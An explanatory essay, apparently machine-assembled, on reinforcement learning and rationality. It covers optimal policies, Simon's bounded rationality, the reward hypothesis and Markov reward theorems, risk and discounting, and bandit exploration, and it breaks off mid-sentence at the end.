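# Can reinforcement learning agents act rationally? Optimal policies and bounded rationality

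## Optimal policies and the meanings of rationality

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward, a number its designers assign to what happens. Researchers define an ideal agent exactly, as one that follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that yields at least as much expected total reward as any other rule. Bounded rationality is a looser body of work in economics, psychology, philosophy and computer science on what it means to decide well with limited knowledge, time and memory. The American social scientist Herbert Simon began it in the 1950s, dissatisfied with economic models in which people know everything relevant and calculate without effort.

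If rationality means following the optimal policy, a reinforcement learning agent that does not follow it falls short of rationality, whatever the cause. Outside small, fully specified problems, most agents fall short. For Simon and his successors the cause matters, because an agent that could not have known or computed the best action may still have been rational in choosing another. The difference is partly historical. The mathematics of optimal policies developed in control engineering and operations research, where someone writes down a problem and wants its solution. Simon started from people and firms, and wanted to know how they reach a decision at all.

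### The formal definition

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the basic loop between agent and environment in general form. The agent acts, the environment changes and returns an observation, and the agent uses the observation to choose its next action. "Agent" here means whatever selects the actions and receives the observations and rewards. A lookup table can be an agent, so calling something an agent does not imply that it has beliefs or intentions.

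The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that sees the state gains nothing from remembering how it got there. But a robot in a maze may see only the stretch in front of it, and two corridors that look the same may require different turns. The robot's location is then a hidden state, and the problem needs a more general model, the partially observable MDP.

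The agent's aim is to collect reward over time, and the usual way of adding it up is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy gives it two purposes. It keeps the sum finite even when the interaction never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also puts more weight on early rewards. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. More literally, 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step.

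A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function gives the expected return from each state to an agent that follows the policy from there on. The optimal policy is then

π⋆ = argmax over π of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the expectation, an average over the chance events in the environment and over any randomness in the policy itself, and "argmax" picks out the policy at which that average is highest. Several policies may tie. Murphy notes that this is an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility, which expected utility theory derives from axioms about consistent preference.

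Nobody could find the optimal policy by comparing all the candidates. With two actions and only 100 states there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways of assigning one action to each state, more than 10³⁰. The American mathematician Richard Bellman found a way round this in the equation that bears his name:

V⋆(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ · E V⋆(s′)]

In words, the equation sets the value of a state s to an agent that acts optimally equal to the maximum, over all actions a, of the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state s′. This holds because a plan can be optimal only if the rest of the plan is optimal from whatever state the first action leads to. Once an agent has the right values, it needs to look only one step ahead to choose the best action. Someone who knows the transition probabilities and rewards of a small MDP can find those values by dynamic programming, which applies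 the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent starts in a state with two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state. Action B gives a reward of 0 and moves the agent to a second state, where it receives a reward of 2 at every step. The return from always choosing A is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The return from choosing B is 2γ/(1 − γ).

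| Discount factor | Return from A | Return from B | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | B |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | either |
| 0.4 | about 1.67 | about 1.33 | A |

The first row agrees with the Bellman equation. With γ = 0.9, the second state is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Choosing A once and then B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so delaying B by one step reduces the agent's return by 0.8.

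Every row has the same payments but a different discount factor γ, which the designer chose. How reasonable the reversal looks depends on what γ stands for. If it is the chance of continuing after each step, γ = 0.4 means that the interaction lasts 1.67 steps on average, and an agent that expects it to end so soon does well to take the 1. If the interaction goes on forever, taking the 1 reflects a steep preference for early reward and gives the agent half of what it could have had at every later step. For tasks without an end, Murphy describes a different objective, the average reward per step, which uses no discount factor and under which B wins by 2 to 1. "Optimal" therefore always means optimal under a stated objective, in a stated environment.

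### Optimal policies and learned policies

The optimal policy of an MDP exists whether or not anyone has computed it. A learned policy is the policy an algorithm has reached when training stops, and it may differ greatly from the optimal one.

Algorithms differ in whether they learn a model of the environment. A model-based learner estimates where each action leads and what reward it brings, then uses those estimates to plan. A model-free learner estimates values, or adjusts its tendencies to act, directly from the rewards it has received. Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, stores a value estimate for each state-action pair. After each step, it moves the estimate for the pair just tried part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Murphy warns that model-free methods can need a great many interactions to find a good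 policy, which is a serious drawback when each interaction takes a lot of time or resources. A model lets the agent predict an action's consequences without trying it.

The example shows how a learned policy can go wrong. Suppose a Q-learner with γ = 0.9 starts with every stored value at zero and always picks the action with the highest stored value. If it tries A first, it receives 1, the stored value of A rises above zero, and it chooses A every time from then on. The stored value of A climbs towards 10, the correct return for always choosing A, while the stored value of B stays at 0, although its true value is 18. The learner correctly estimates the value of the policy it follows but never finds the better one.

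Some random exploration fixes this failure. In a finite MDP, Q-learning with a table of values reaches an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its adjustments at a suitable rate. For larger problems, designers have to replace the table with an approximation such as a neural network, and Q-learning may then fail to converge, according to Murphy. Methods that adjust the policy directly are proven to converge for many common kinds of policy, but only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Training may therefore miss an optimal policy even when the agent behaves well, so an agent's poor behaviour is not evidence against the definition of an optimal policy.

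### What "rational" can mean

Many computer scientists first meet the term "rational agent" in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), which describes a rational agent as one that does the right thing. To a first approximation, the right action is the one that makes the agent most successful. Russell and Norvig call the criterion for success the performance measure. Montana State University's lecture notes on the book, *Chapter 2.1*, give the full definition: for each possible sequence of percepts (everything the agent has sensed so far), a rational agent selects the action that it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given the evidence in that sequence and whatever knowledge its designers built in. The agent does not have to be omniscient, since it maximises expected performance and may still be unlucky.

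An optimal policy also maximises an expectation, so an unlucky outcome does not make it less optimal either. But optimality is an objective standard, because the expected return is calculated from the environment's true probabilities, which the agent may have had no means of learning. Russell and Norvig's standard is relative to the agent's evidence. Suppose the agent in the example has good but misleading evidence that the second state gives no reward. Choosing A is then rational by Russell and Norvig's definition, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it is 8 units worse than optimal.

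Russell and Norvig's definition, however, leaves out the effort of working out which action has the highest expected performance, which was one of Simon's concerns. The "economic man" of the models he criticised has complete information about the options, foresees their consequences perfectly and can solve any optimisation problem that the choice presents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon's 1955 aim of replacing this "global rationality" with rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually possess, in the kinds of environment where they live. Simon meant the theory to consider the limits of the mind and the character of its surroundings together.

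In the 1976 chapter *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon later drew a second distinction. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to given goals under given conditions. Once the goals are fixed, which behaviour is rational depends only on the environment. His example is finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements at known prices, a problem with one right answer whoever solves it. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so judging it means examining the process that produced it. Simon observed that economists mostly had the substantive sense in mind and psychologists the procedural one, which helped to explain why they had so little to say to each other.

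The meanings of rationality differ in practice when a best answer exists but nobody can find it. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 quadrillion possible tours, and the number grows rapidly as cities are added. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions, because it is pointless to prescribe a solution that no practical procedure can find. Algorithms have since found exact solutions for far more cities than listing every tour would allow, but some instances still cannot be solved exactly. Simon's other example was chess, where expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move. They recognise patterns of pieces from memory, search a few promising lines, and stop when a move looks good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Programs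 now beat every human player, but nobody has computed an optimal policy for the game.

An optimal policy is a substantive standard in this sense. It depends on the reward, the available actions and the environment, so an agent that looks up the right actions in a table meets it as well as one that works them out. Simon regarded the study of computational efficiency as a normative theory of procedural rationality. Much research on reinforcement learning algorithms fits that description, because it compares methods by how much computation or experience they need.

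Alex Kacelnik, a behavioural ecologist, sorted the uses of "rational" by discipline. Philosophers and psychologists tend to mean beliefs and choices that result from reasoning. Economists mean consistent preferences, whatever produces them, and biologists mean behaviour that promotes an organism's evolutionary success. In *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities*, Berg and Gigerenzer discuss work in which Kacelnik and two colleagues showed that the economists' consistency axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour. Some animals keep sampling food sources that yield less energy in the short term, because the sampling tells them when conditions change. This habit serves the animals well, but their preferences seem to run in a circle to an observer who records only their choices. An animal could also rank its foods consistently and still put a poisonous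 one at the top.

The optimal policy best fits the economists' sense of rationality among the three that Kacelnik distinguishes. Expected return assigns each policy a number, so the ranking of policies is transitive. This sense of rationality does not depend on whether the reward tracks anything good or whether the agent reasons.

### Standards, advice and descriptions

Some of the disagreement about rationality comes from confusing normative, prescriptive and descriptive theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes with an example from arithmetic. The normative standard for arithmetic is a set of axioms that determine whether a sum is correct. A prescriptive theory recommends how someone should add, given their abilities, so a good curriculum for children differs from one for adults even though the same axioms apply to both. A descriptive theory is an account of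 how people or machines actually add, and the mistakes they make do not refute the axioms.

Simon recounts a guessing experiment that illustrates the three meanings of rationality. Subjects see a random sequence in which one symbol appears 70 per cent of the time, and they earn a reward for each correct prediction. The best policy is to predict the more common symbol every time, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern and end up guessing each symbol about as often as it appears, which lowers their accuracy to 58 per cent. This descriptive finding doesn't change the normative standard. It is less obvious what to advise, because looking for patterns is sensible where sequences tend to have them, and the subjects seem to have treated this sequence as if it had one.

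The definition of the optimal policy is normative. A defender of bounded rationality can respond to it in two ways. The modest response is to accept maximum expected return as the standard and offer better advice to agents that cannot reach it. Simon's early work took this approach; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not at first give up expected utility as the norm. The bolder response is to replace the standard itself, so that an agent that does as well as its limits allow counts as fully rational.

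*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the field and finds no unified definition of a rational agent. Depending on the author, a rational decision may be the one closest to what a human would choose, the one with the best outcome, or a good one reached as fast as possible. The survey also reviews Russell's list of candidate goals. Perfect rationality maximises expected utility with every action. Calculative rationality would eventually produce the same choice, but perhaps too late to be of use. The list also includes Simon's bounded rationality, as well as bounded optimality, which means running the best program that the agent's hardware allows. The survey uses perfect rationality as the standard in its own discussion of irrational behaviour, so the random actions of an exploring reinforcement learner count as "irrational" even though they serve the pursuit of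 reward. Much the same is true of Kacelnik's sampling animals.

### What the formal definition assumes

The definition of an optimal policy contains five assumptions, and the bounded accounts of rationality challenge or modify each of them.

1. **The reward.** A single number at each step captures everything worth pursuing, and the discounted sum combines those numbers correctly over time.
2. **The known environment.** The expectation uses the true probabilities and rewards, which, as Murphy says, the agent usually does not know.
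3. **Free computation.** Finding the maximum costs nothing and takes no time. Murphy calls the exact solution "wildly intractable" when part of the state is hidden, even for an agent with a perfect model.
4. **The unrestricted policy.** The maximum ranges over all policies, including those that need finer observations or more memory than the agent has. Restricting the range changes which policy is best, and it gives simple rules a chance to succeed through their fit with a particular environment, which psychologists call ecological rationality.
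5. **The fixed target.** The environment keeps the same rules while the agent learns. Other agents that learn at the same time, or a world that changes, can make today's best policy a poor one tomorrow.

Even if an agent satisfied all five, we still might not know whether training had made it pursue its reward, or whether pursuing reward would amount to acting for reasons.

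## Whether rational goals can be expressed as reward

The definition of an optimal policy assumes that a designer can express a goal as a number for each step, and that the sum of those numbers ranks every course of action correctly. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) quotes his claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

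David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a stronger claim in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, serves the maximisation of reward, and that an agent could acquire these abilities by learning to maximise reward in a rich enough environment. One of their examples is a squirrel, which needs to see, climb and remember where it buried its nuts to get as much food as possible. The mathematical work on reward and preference mostly concerns Sutton's hypothesis. Even if reward could represent every goal, we would still need evidence on whether learning to maximise it produces the squirrel's abilities.

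The reward hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is a single desired policy. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) observe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, a designer can then give +1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write down that reward already knows what to do in every state. Bowling and colleagues object that this notion of a goal leaves almost nothing for intelligence to compute. Both groups therefore take a goal to be a set of preferences that ranks everything that might happen.

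Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence, and the preferences it expresses to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they rank the options in the same order. Whether reward can capture rational goals then depends on which rankings are rational and which of those a reward function can reproduce.

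### The expected utility axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of rational preference in the 1940s. Their theory covers preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible outcome. The theory has four axioms, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with a choice between an apple, a banana and chocolate.

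1. Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent. A shopper who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this axiom. A shopper who has no view about how they compare does not.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who likes apples more than bananas, and bananas more than chocolate, should like apples more than chocolate.
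3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Suppose one coin pays an apple on heads and another pays a banana on heads, and both pay chocolate on tails. A shopper who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, because the coins differ only on heads.
4. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For the shopper, there must be some chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, that is worth the same as a banana for certain.

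Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities can be calculated from the break-even points in the continuity axiom. For example, if an apple has utility 1 and chocolate has utility 0, and the agent is indifferent between a banana and a 70 per cent chance of an apple with chocolate otherwise, then the banana has utility 0.7. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the fixed points of a temperature scale, and any other two values that keep apples above chocolate would represent the same preferences.

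### From utility to reward

In reinforcement learning, the outcome is a whole history, the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. The four axioms guarantee a utility for each history but not a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues describe an easy way to get one, by setting the reward for each step to the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, so the agent that collects the most reward has the best history.

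Such a reward may depend on everything that happened before, but the standard algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For example, if the third coffee of the morning is worth less than the first, the reward for drinking a coffee depends on how many cups came earlier.

Bowling and colleagues identify the missing condition in a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t for a single step and t·A for that step followed by the history A. The axiom requires that each step t have a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, that makes the agent indifferent between two lotteries for every A and B:

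- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A.

With expected utilities, the condition reduces to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

A first step can therefore shrink or preserve the difference between two futures, but it cannot reverse their order. Suppose a week in the mountains has a utility of 10, a week by the sea has a utility of 4, and either week follows a tiring train journey with a reward of −1 and a γ of 0.5. With the journey included, the mountains are worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 and the sea is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 3. Both lotteries in the axiom are then worth 4: the first is ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 4, and the second is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10.

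The result is the Markov Reward Theorem. Preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the five axioms if and only if a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) exist such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and every history h that follows it. The proof in this direction takes only a few lines. It gives the empty history a utility of 0 and puts it in place of B, which makes r(t) the utility of the step on its own. When γ(t) is the same number below 1 at every step, the formula gives the ordinary discounted return. When it is 1 throughout, rewards simply add up, and when it falls to 0 at the end of a task, nothing after that point counts.

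According to the theorem, Sutton's hypothesis holds for goals that meet the five axioms and fails for the rest. The preferences may belong to the agent or to a designer who supplies the reward. The theorem does not guarantee that an agent trained on the reward will adopt the designer's goal.

Two earlier papers derived similar formulas from different axioms. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from it. Besides versions of the four classical axioms, he requires that the agent ignore any difference between policies that never affects what happens, and that the distant future eventually count for little. His remaining axiom, dynamic consistency, says that if an agent prefers one plan to another before acting, it must still prefer that plan after acting. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh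 add only one axiom to the classical four, memorylessness, under which the past never changes which of two futures the agent prefers.

| Work | Added to the classical axioms | Form of the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Three axioms, including dynamic consistency | Reward plus a multiple of future utility; the multiplier may exceed 1 at some steps |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Memorylessness | Reward plus any positive multiple of future utility |
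| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Additivity, a stronger condition | A plain sum of rewards |
| Bowling and colleagues | Temporal γ-indifference | Reward plus a multiple of future utility, from 0 to 1 |

None of these sets of axioms requires the constant discount factor of the standard definition, and Pitis gives an example in which no such factor works. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down a level but cannot climb back. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. A fixed discount factor imposes a relation between the utility of staying on a path forever and the utility lost by staying there one step longer, and the utilities in this example do not satisfy it. With a factor of 0.9, rewards that give the best plans their correct utilities give the high path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their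 order.

A designer can still choose rewards that make the most preferred policy optimal. Pitis proves that for every fixed discount factor below 1, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal and gives the right value to each first action followed by that policy. The ranking of worse policies may be reversed, as in the cliff example. This does no harm if the agent finds the optimal policy, but an agent with limited time and memory has to choose among the worse ones, where a higher return may mean a worse result by the preferences that the reward was supposed to represent.

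### A goal that no Markov reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that a Markov reward sometimes cannot separate a set of acceptable policies from all the others, even in simple cases. In one example, the agent has two actions and visits two states equally often whatever it does. A policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states.

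A canteen cook faces the same problem if she serves lunch on Monday and Tuesday and wants to offer fish on one day and meat on the other. The reward for Monday's lunch can depend on the day and the dish, and so can the reward for Tuesday's. The values of the four possible plans, with Monday's dish first, then satisfy

V(fish, meat) + V(meat, fish) = V(fish, fish) + V(meat, meat)

because each side contains the same four rewards: fish on Monday, meat on Monday, fish on Tuesday and meat on Tuesday. If both varied menus were better than both repetitive ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of rewards can bring that about. Discounting does not help, since it multiplies both of Tuesday's rewards by the same factor.

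The cook's preference for a varied menu violates the fifth axiom, although it is not irrational. After fish on Monday she prefers meat on Tuesday, and after meat she prefers fish, so Monday's meal reverses her ranking of Tuesday's options.

The remedy is to add Monday's dish to the description of Tuesday. "Tuesday after fish" and "Tuesday after meat" become different states, and the cook can give a reward of 1 for a change of dish. Bowling and colleagues cite later work in which Abel and others resolved the case this way. Whether a goal satisfies the fifth axiom thus depends more on whether the state records enough of the past than on whether the goal is reasonable. However, every fact about the past that matters to the goal multiplies the number of states, and a goal that depends on the whole history needs a complete record of it.

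The cook could also avoid the problem by rewarding only fish on Monday and meat on Tuesday. She would get a varied menu, but the two menus would no longer earn the same reward. If the fish arrived late on Monday, an agent that served meat would have no reason to switch Tuesday's lunch to fish.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, typically with four states and three actions, and checked each set for a suitable reward. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. Random sets are not a sample of the goals people have, so the results are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. The researchers also provided an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports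 that none exists. The algorithm works only when the environment is known, and they proved that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### Money pumps and incomplete preferences

The classical defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a shopper prefers chocolate to an apple, a banana to chocolate, and an apple to a banana. Holding an apple, he pays a penny to swap it for chocolate, another penny to swap the chocolate for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. He wanted every trade, but he ends up with the same apple and three pence less. He would lose all his money if he repeated the cycle often enough.

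A shopper who foresees the whole series of trades might refuse the first one. Defenders of the money-pump argument, such as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, have answered with versions in which an agent that reasons backwards from the last offer still ends up paying. The argument also requires a correct description of the options. The apparent circle in the choices of Kacelnik's animals may disappear once the information they gain by sampling counts as part of what they choose.

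Completeness is harder to defend. Someone may have no preference between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra £500 a year for the lawyer should make her prefer law, just as it would decide a choice between two identical jobs. If it does not, the careers may be incommensurable, which means no common scale measures both. Bowling and colleagues mention another example, justice and mercy, from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

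Incomplete preferences also allow a money pump. The woman starts with an offer from the law firm at the higher salary. She swaps it for the place in the orchestra, then swaps that for the law job at the lower salary. She does not consider either new option worse than the one she gives up, but she ends up with a job she likes less than the one she began with.

Unlike the shopper, she did not want either trade; her preferences merely permitted both. She can keep her incomplete preferences and still avoid a sure loss from such swaps if she never accepts an option worse than one she has already given up. But she must remember what she has turned down, and two people with the same offers may rightly choose differently because their pasts differ. On this view, rationality does not require every agent to have complete preferences, though completeness is convenient for agents that keep no such records.

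Reward maximisation can still be useful when completeness fails. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory without that axiom. In his theory, a utility function gives a higher number to whatever the agent strictly prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. An agent that maximises such a utility never picks an option when it prefers another available one. However, its reward includes judgements that the person never made. The agent treats the lawyer and the clarinettist as comparable, and would change careers for £500 if their utilities were close enough.

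### Several goals at once

An autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and economical, and its designer has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid an accident. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to them, disputes that this is the right general approach. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof by Miura that rewards with several components can capture goals that a single number cannot, but add that these extra goals violate at least one of the axioms.

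A common alternative to weights is to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Suppose the taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above. The fast route earns 10 and scores −1, the slow route earns 4 and scores 1, and staying parked earns nothing and scores 3. The slow route is better than the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the taxi drives or stays parked. On average, the plan with the fast route earns 5 and scores 1, while the plan with the slow route earns 2 and scores 2. Both plans are within the limit, so the one with the fast route is now better because it earns more. Adding the same chance of staying parked to both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

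Bowling and colleagues find a related failure more troubling. The agent plans to take the fast route if the coin comes up heads. Once heads comes up, however, the taxi is certain to drive, and the fast route breaks the limit again. The agent would then abandon its plan, even though the plan already allowed for heads. This plan is hard to defend for a single taxi, because the chance that it might have stayed parked does not make passengers on the road any safer. But if a company has many taxis and half of them are parked, a limit on the average makes sense because the average describes the actual fleet.

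*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) extends the objection to living things. It argues that because an animal's temperature and blood sugar have lethal limits, its drives work as minimum conditions to satisfy, not quantities to maximise, and so violate independence. This is right if the animal keeps its total risk of death below a fixed level. Lethal limits alone don't establish it, because a large penalty for death can represent them. Such a penalty is inadequate only if no benefit could justify even the smallest risk of death. That preference violates continuity, and an animal that had it could never leave its burrow to feed.

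### Attitudes to risk

Many people would take £40 for certain over a coin flip for £100 or nothing, although the flip is worth £50 on average. This caution is compatible with all the axioms. If the utility of money is its square root, £40 has a utility of 6.3 and the flip has an expected utility of 5. Each additional pound adds less utility than the one before, so an agent that takes the £40 is still maximising expected utility.

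Other attitudes to risk depend on the spread of possible results. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1, so the agent prefers the second policy even though its average reward is lower.

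The best policy depends on the first result, so a Markov reward can make it optimal only if the state records that result. Recording it doesn't make the preference any more sensible. Always choosing 1 never gives less than the policy the agent prefers and gives more half the time, but the agent rejects it because the total would be less predictable. The independence axiom rules out this preference, which seems right here.

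A better case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. Both choices offer the same alternatives on 11 chances in 100. The other 89 chances pay £1 million under either option in the first choice, and nothing under either option in the second. By independence those 89 chances should make no difference, so people with both preferences violate it.

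The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that such people may be rational. Her theory lets an agent give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble, yet never recommends an option that another beats in every respect. Defenders of independence reply that these agents, like the taxi, may change their minds about a plan halfway through it. The agent can still keep to its plan, but it then acts on risks that are already past. This disagreement remains open, and standard reward maximisation assumes independence. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which rewards can express risk-sensitive goals, goals with several objectives, and goals that concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. A trained agent may also be cautious because of how it learned, without any preference about risk.

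Even the scope of the independence axiom is a choice. Some reinforcement learning methods give an agent a bonus for keeping its actions random. This seems to conflict with expected utility theory, because a random mixture of two actions cannot have a higher expected utility than the better of them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves the conflict by applying the axiom only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own randomness. The bonus then represents a preference about how to act, which is consistent with the axioms.

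### Discounting and changes of mind

A person may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, yet take the $100 when the 100 days have passed rather than wait one more day for the $110. Bowling and colleagues use this familiar reversal to illustrate inconsistency over time. It cannot happen with a constant discount factor. If the factor is 0.95 per day, the $110 is worth 110 × 0.95 = $104.50 on the day the $100 falls due, and the ratio between the two values is the same on every earlier day.

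Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often use to describe human and animal choices, can produce the reversal. Suppose a payment's value is its amount divided by 1 + 0.2 × the delay in days. One hundred days before the $100 is due, it is worth $4.76, and the $110 due a day later is worth $5.19. When the $100 falls due, it is worth $100 and the $110 is worth only $91.70. Someone who foresees this change might pay to commit to a choice in advance, while someone who does not might pay for a plan and then pay again to get out of it.

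A rational agent can discount hyperbolically. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that this kind of discounting can arise when a reward has a constant but unknown risk of disappearing. An agent still waiting after 100 days has evidence that the risk is low, so it should discount the last day much less than it would have discounted the first. With the same numbers, the $110 is worth about $109 on day 100, and the agent waits as planned. The inconsistent person is irrational because they restart the discount curve each day and so ignore that evidence.

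Consistency over time therefore rules out discounting by distance from the present when the agent has learned nothing. It allows the discount factor to vary between steps, and the theorems of Pitis and of Bowling and colleagues both let the factor depend on what happens. Consistency also does not determine how patient an agent should be. Factors of 0.4 and 0.9 are equally consistent, although they lead to different actions in the earlier two-action example.

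### A repeated gamble

The physicist Ole Peters has raised a more general objection to averaging over possible outcomes. In his example, a player repeatedly stakes all her wealth on a fair coin. Heads raises her wealth by 50 per cent and tails lowers it by 40 per cent. Average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If she starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, her expected wealth is about £13,150, but 50 heads and 50 tails would leave her with 52 pence. Only about one player in seven ends up ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average.

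Peters concludes that a person who lives through one sequence of rounds should care about how her wealth grows over time, not about an average over many players. This is a convincing argument against maximising expected money, but it doesn't refute expected utility theory, which has never required utility to be proportional to money. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic utility in 1738. With that utility, each round changes the player's expected utility by ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.05, so she should refuse. If she can choose her stake, she maximises the same expected utility by staking a quarter of her wealth each round, and her typical wealth then grows by about 0.6 per cent per round.

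A designer can turn either attitude into a Markov reward by including current wealth in the state. If the reward is the change in wealth and there is no discounting, the optimal policy is to stake everything in every round. If the reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth, the rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth relative to the start, and an agent that maximises them will not stake everything. Peters regards the logarithm as a consequence of how wealth multiplies, not of anyone's taste for risk. His criterion explains why logarithmic utility suits a long series of multiplying bets, but it gives less guidance for a single bet or for someone who needs a fixed sum by a deadline. In those cases, the designer still has to base the reward on what the person wants.

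## Acting rationally without knowing the environment

Even an agent with the right reward starts without knowing its environment. It can learn the true probabilities and rewards only by acting, and some of its actions will turn out badly.

Suppose an agent has ten pulls to divide between two levers. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and call each lever an arm. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. The unknown arm gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent thinks the probability that it gives 1 is 0.4. One pull is enough to find out. An agent that always pulls the safe arm collects 5. An agent that tries the unknown arm once and then keeps the better arm collects 10 if the unknown arm gives 1 and 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 if it gives 0, for an expected total of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7.

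The agent should therefore try the arm. In 60 per cent of cases, however, the arm is bad, and trying it once earns 0.5 less than the optimal policy of playing safe all ten times. In those cases the first pull is wrong by the objective standard, which uses the true values, but right by the evidence-relative standard, which uses what the agent had reason to believe. An agent that knew in advance which kind of arm it faced would average 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, which is 0.3 more than the best an agent can average without that knowledge.

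### A measure based on the true environment

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adopt the objective standard. They consider an agent that trains in one environment, such as a simulator, and then acts in another, the deployment environment. They call an action perfectly rational if it maximises the true value function in deployment, even if that function is hidden from the agent. Any other action has a rational value loss, the value that the agent gives up by choosing it:

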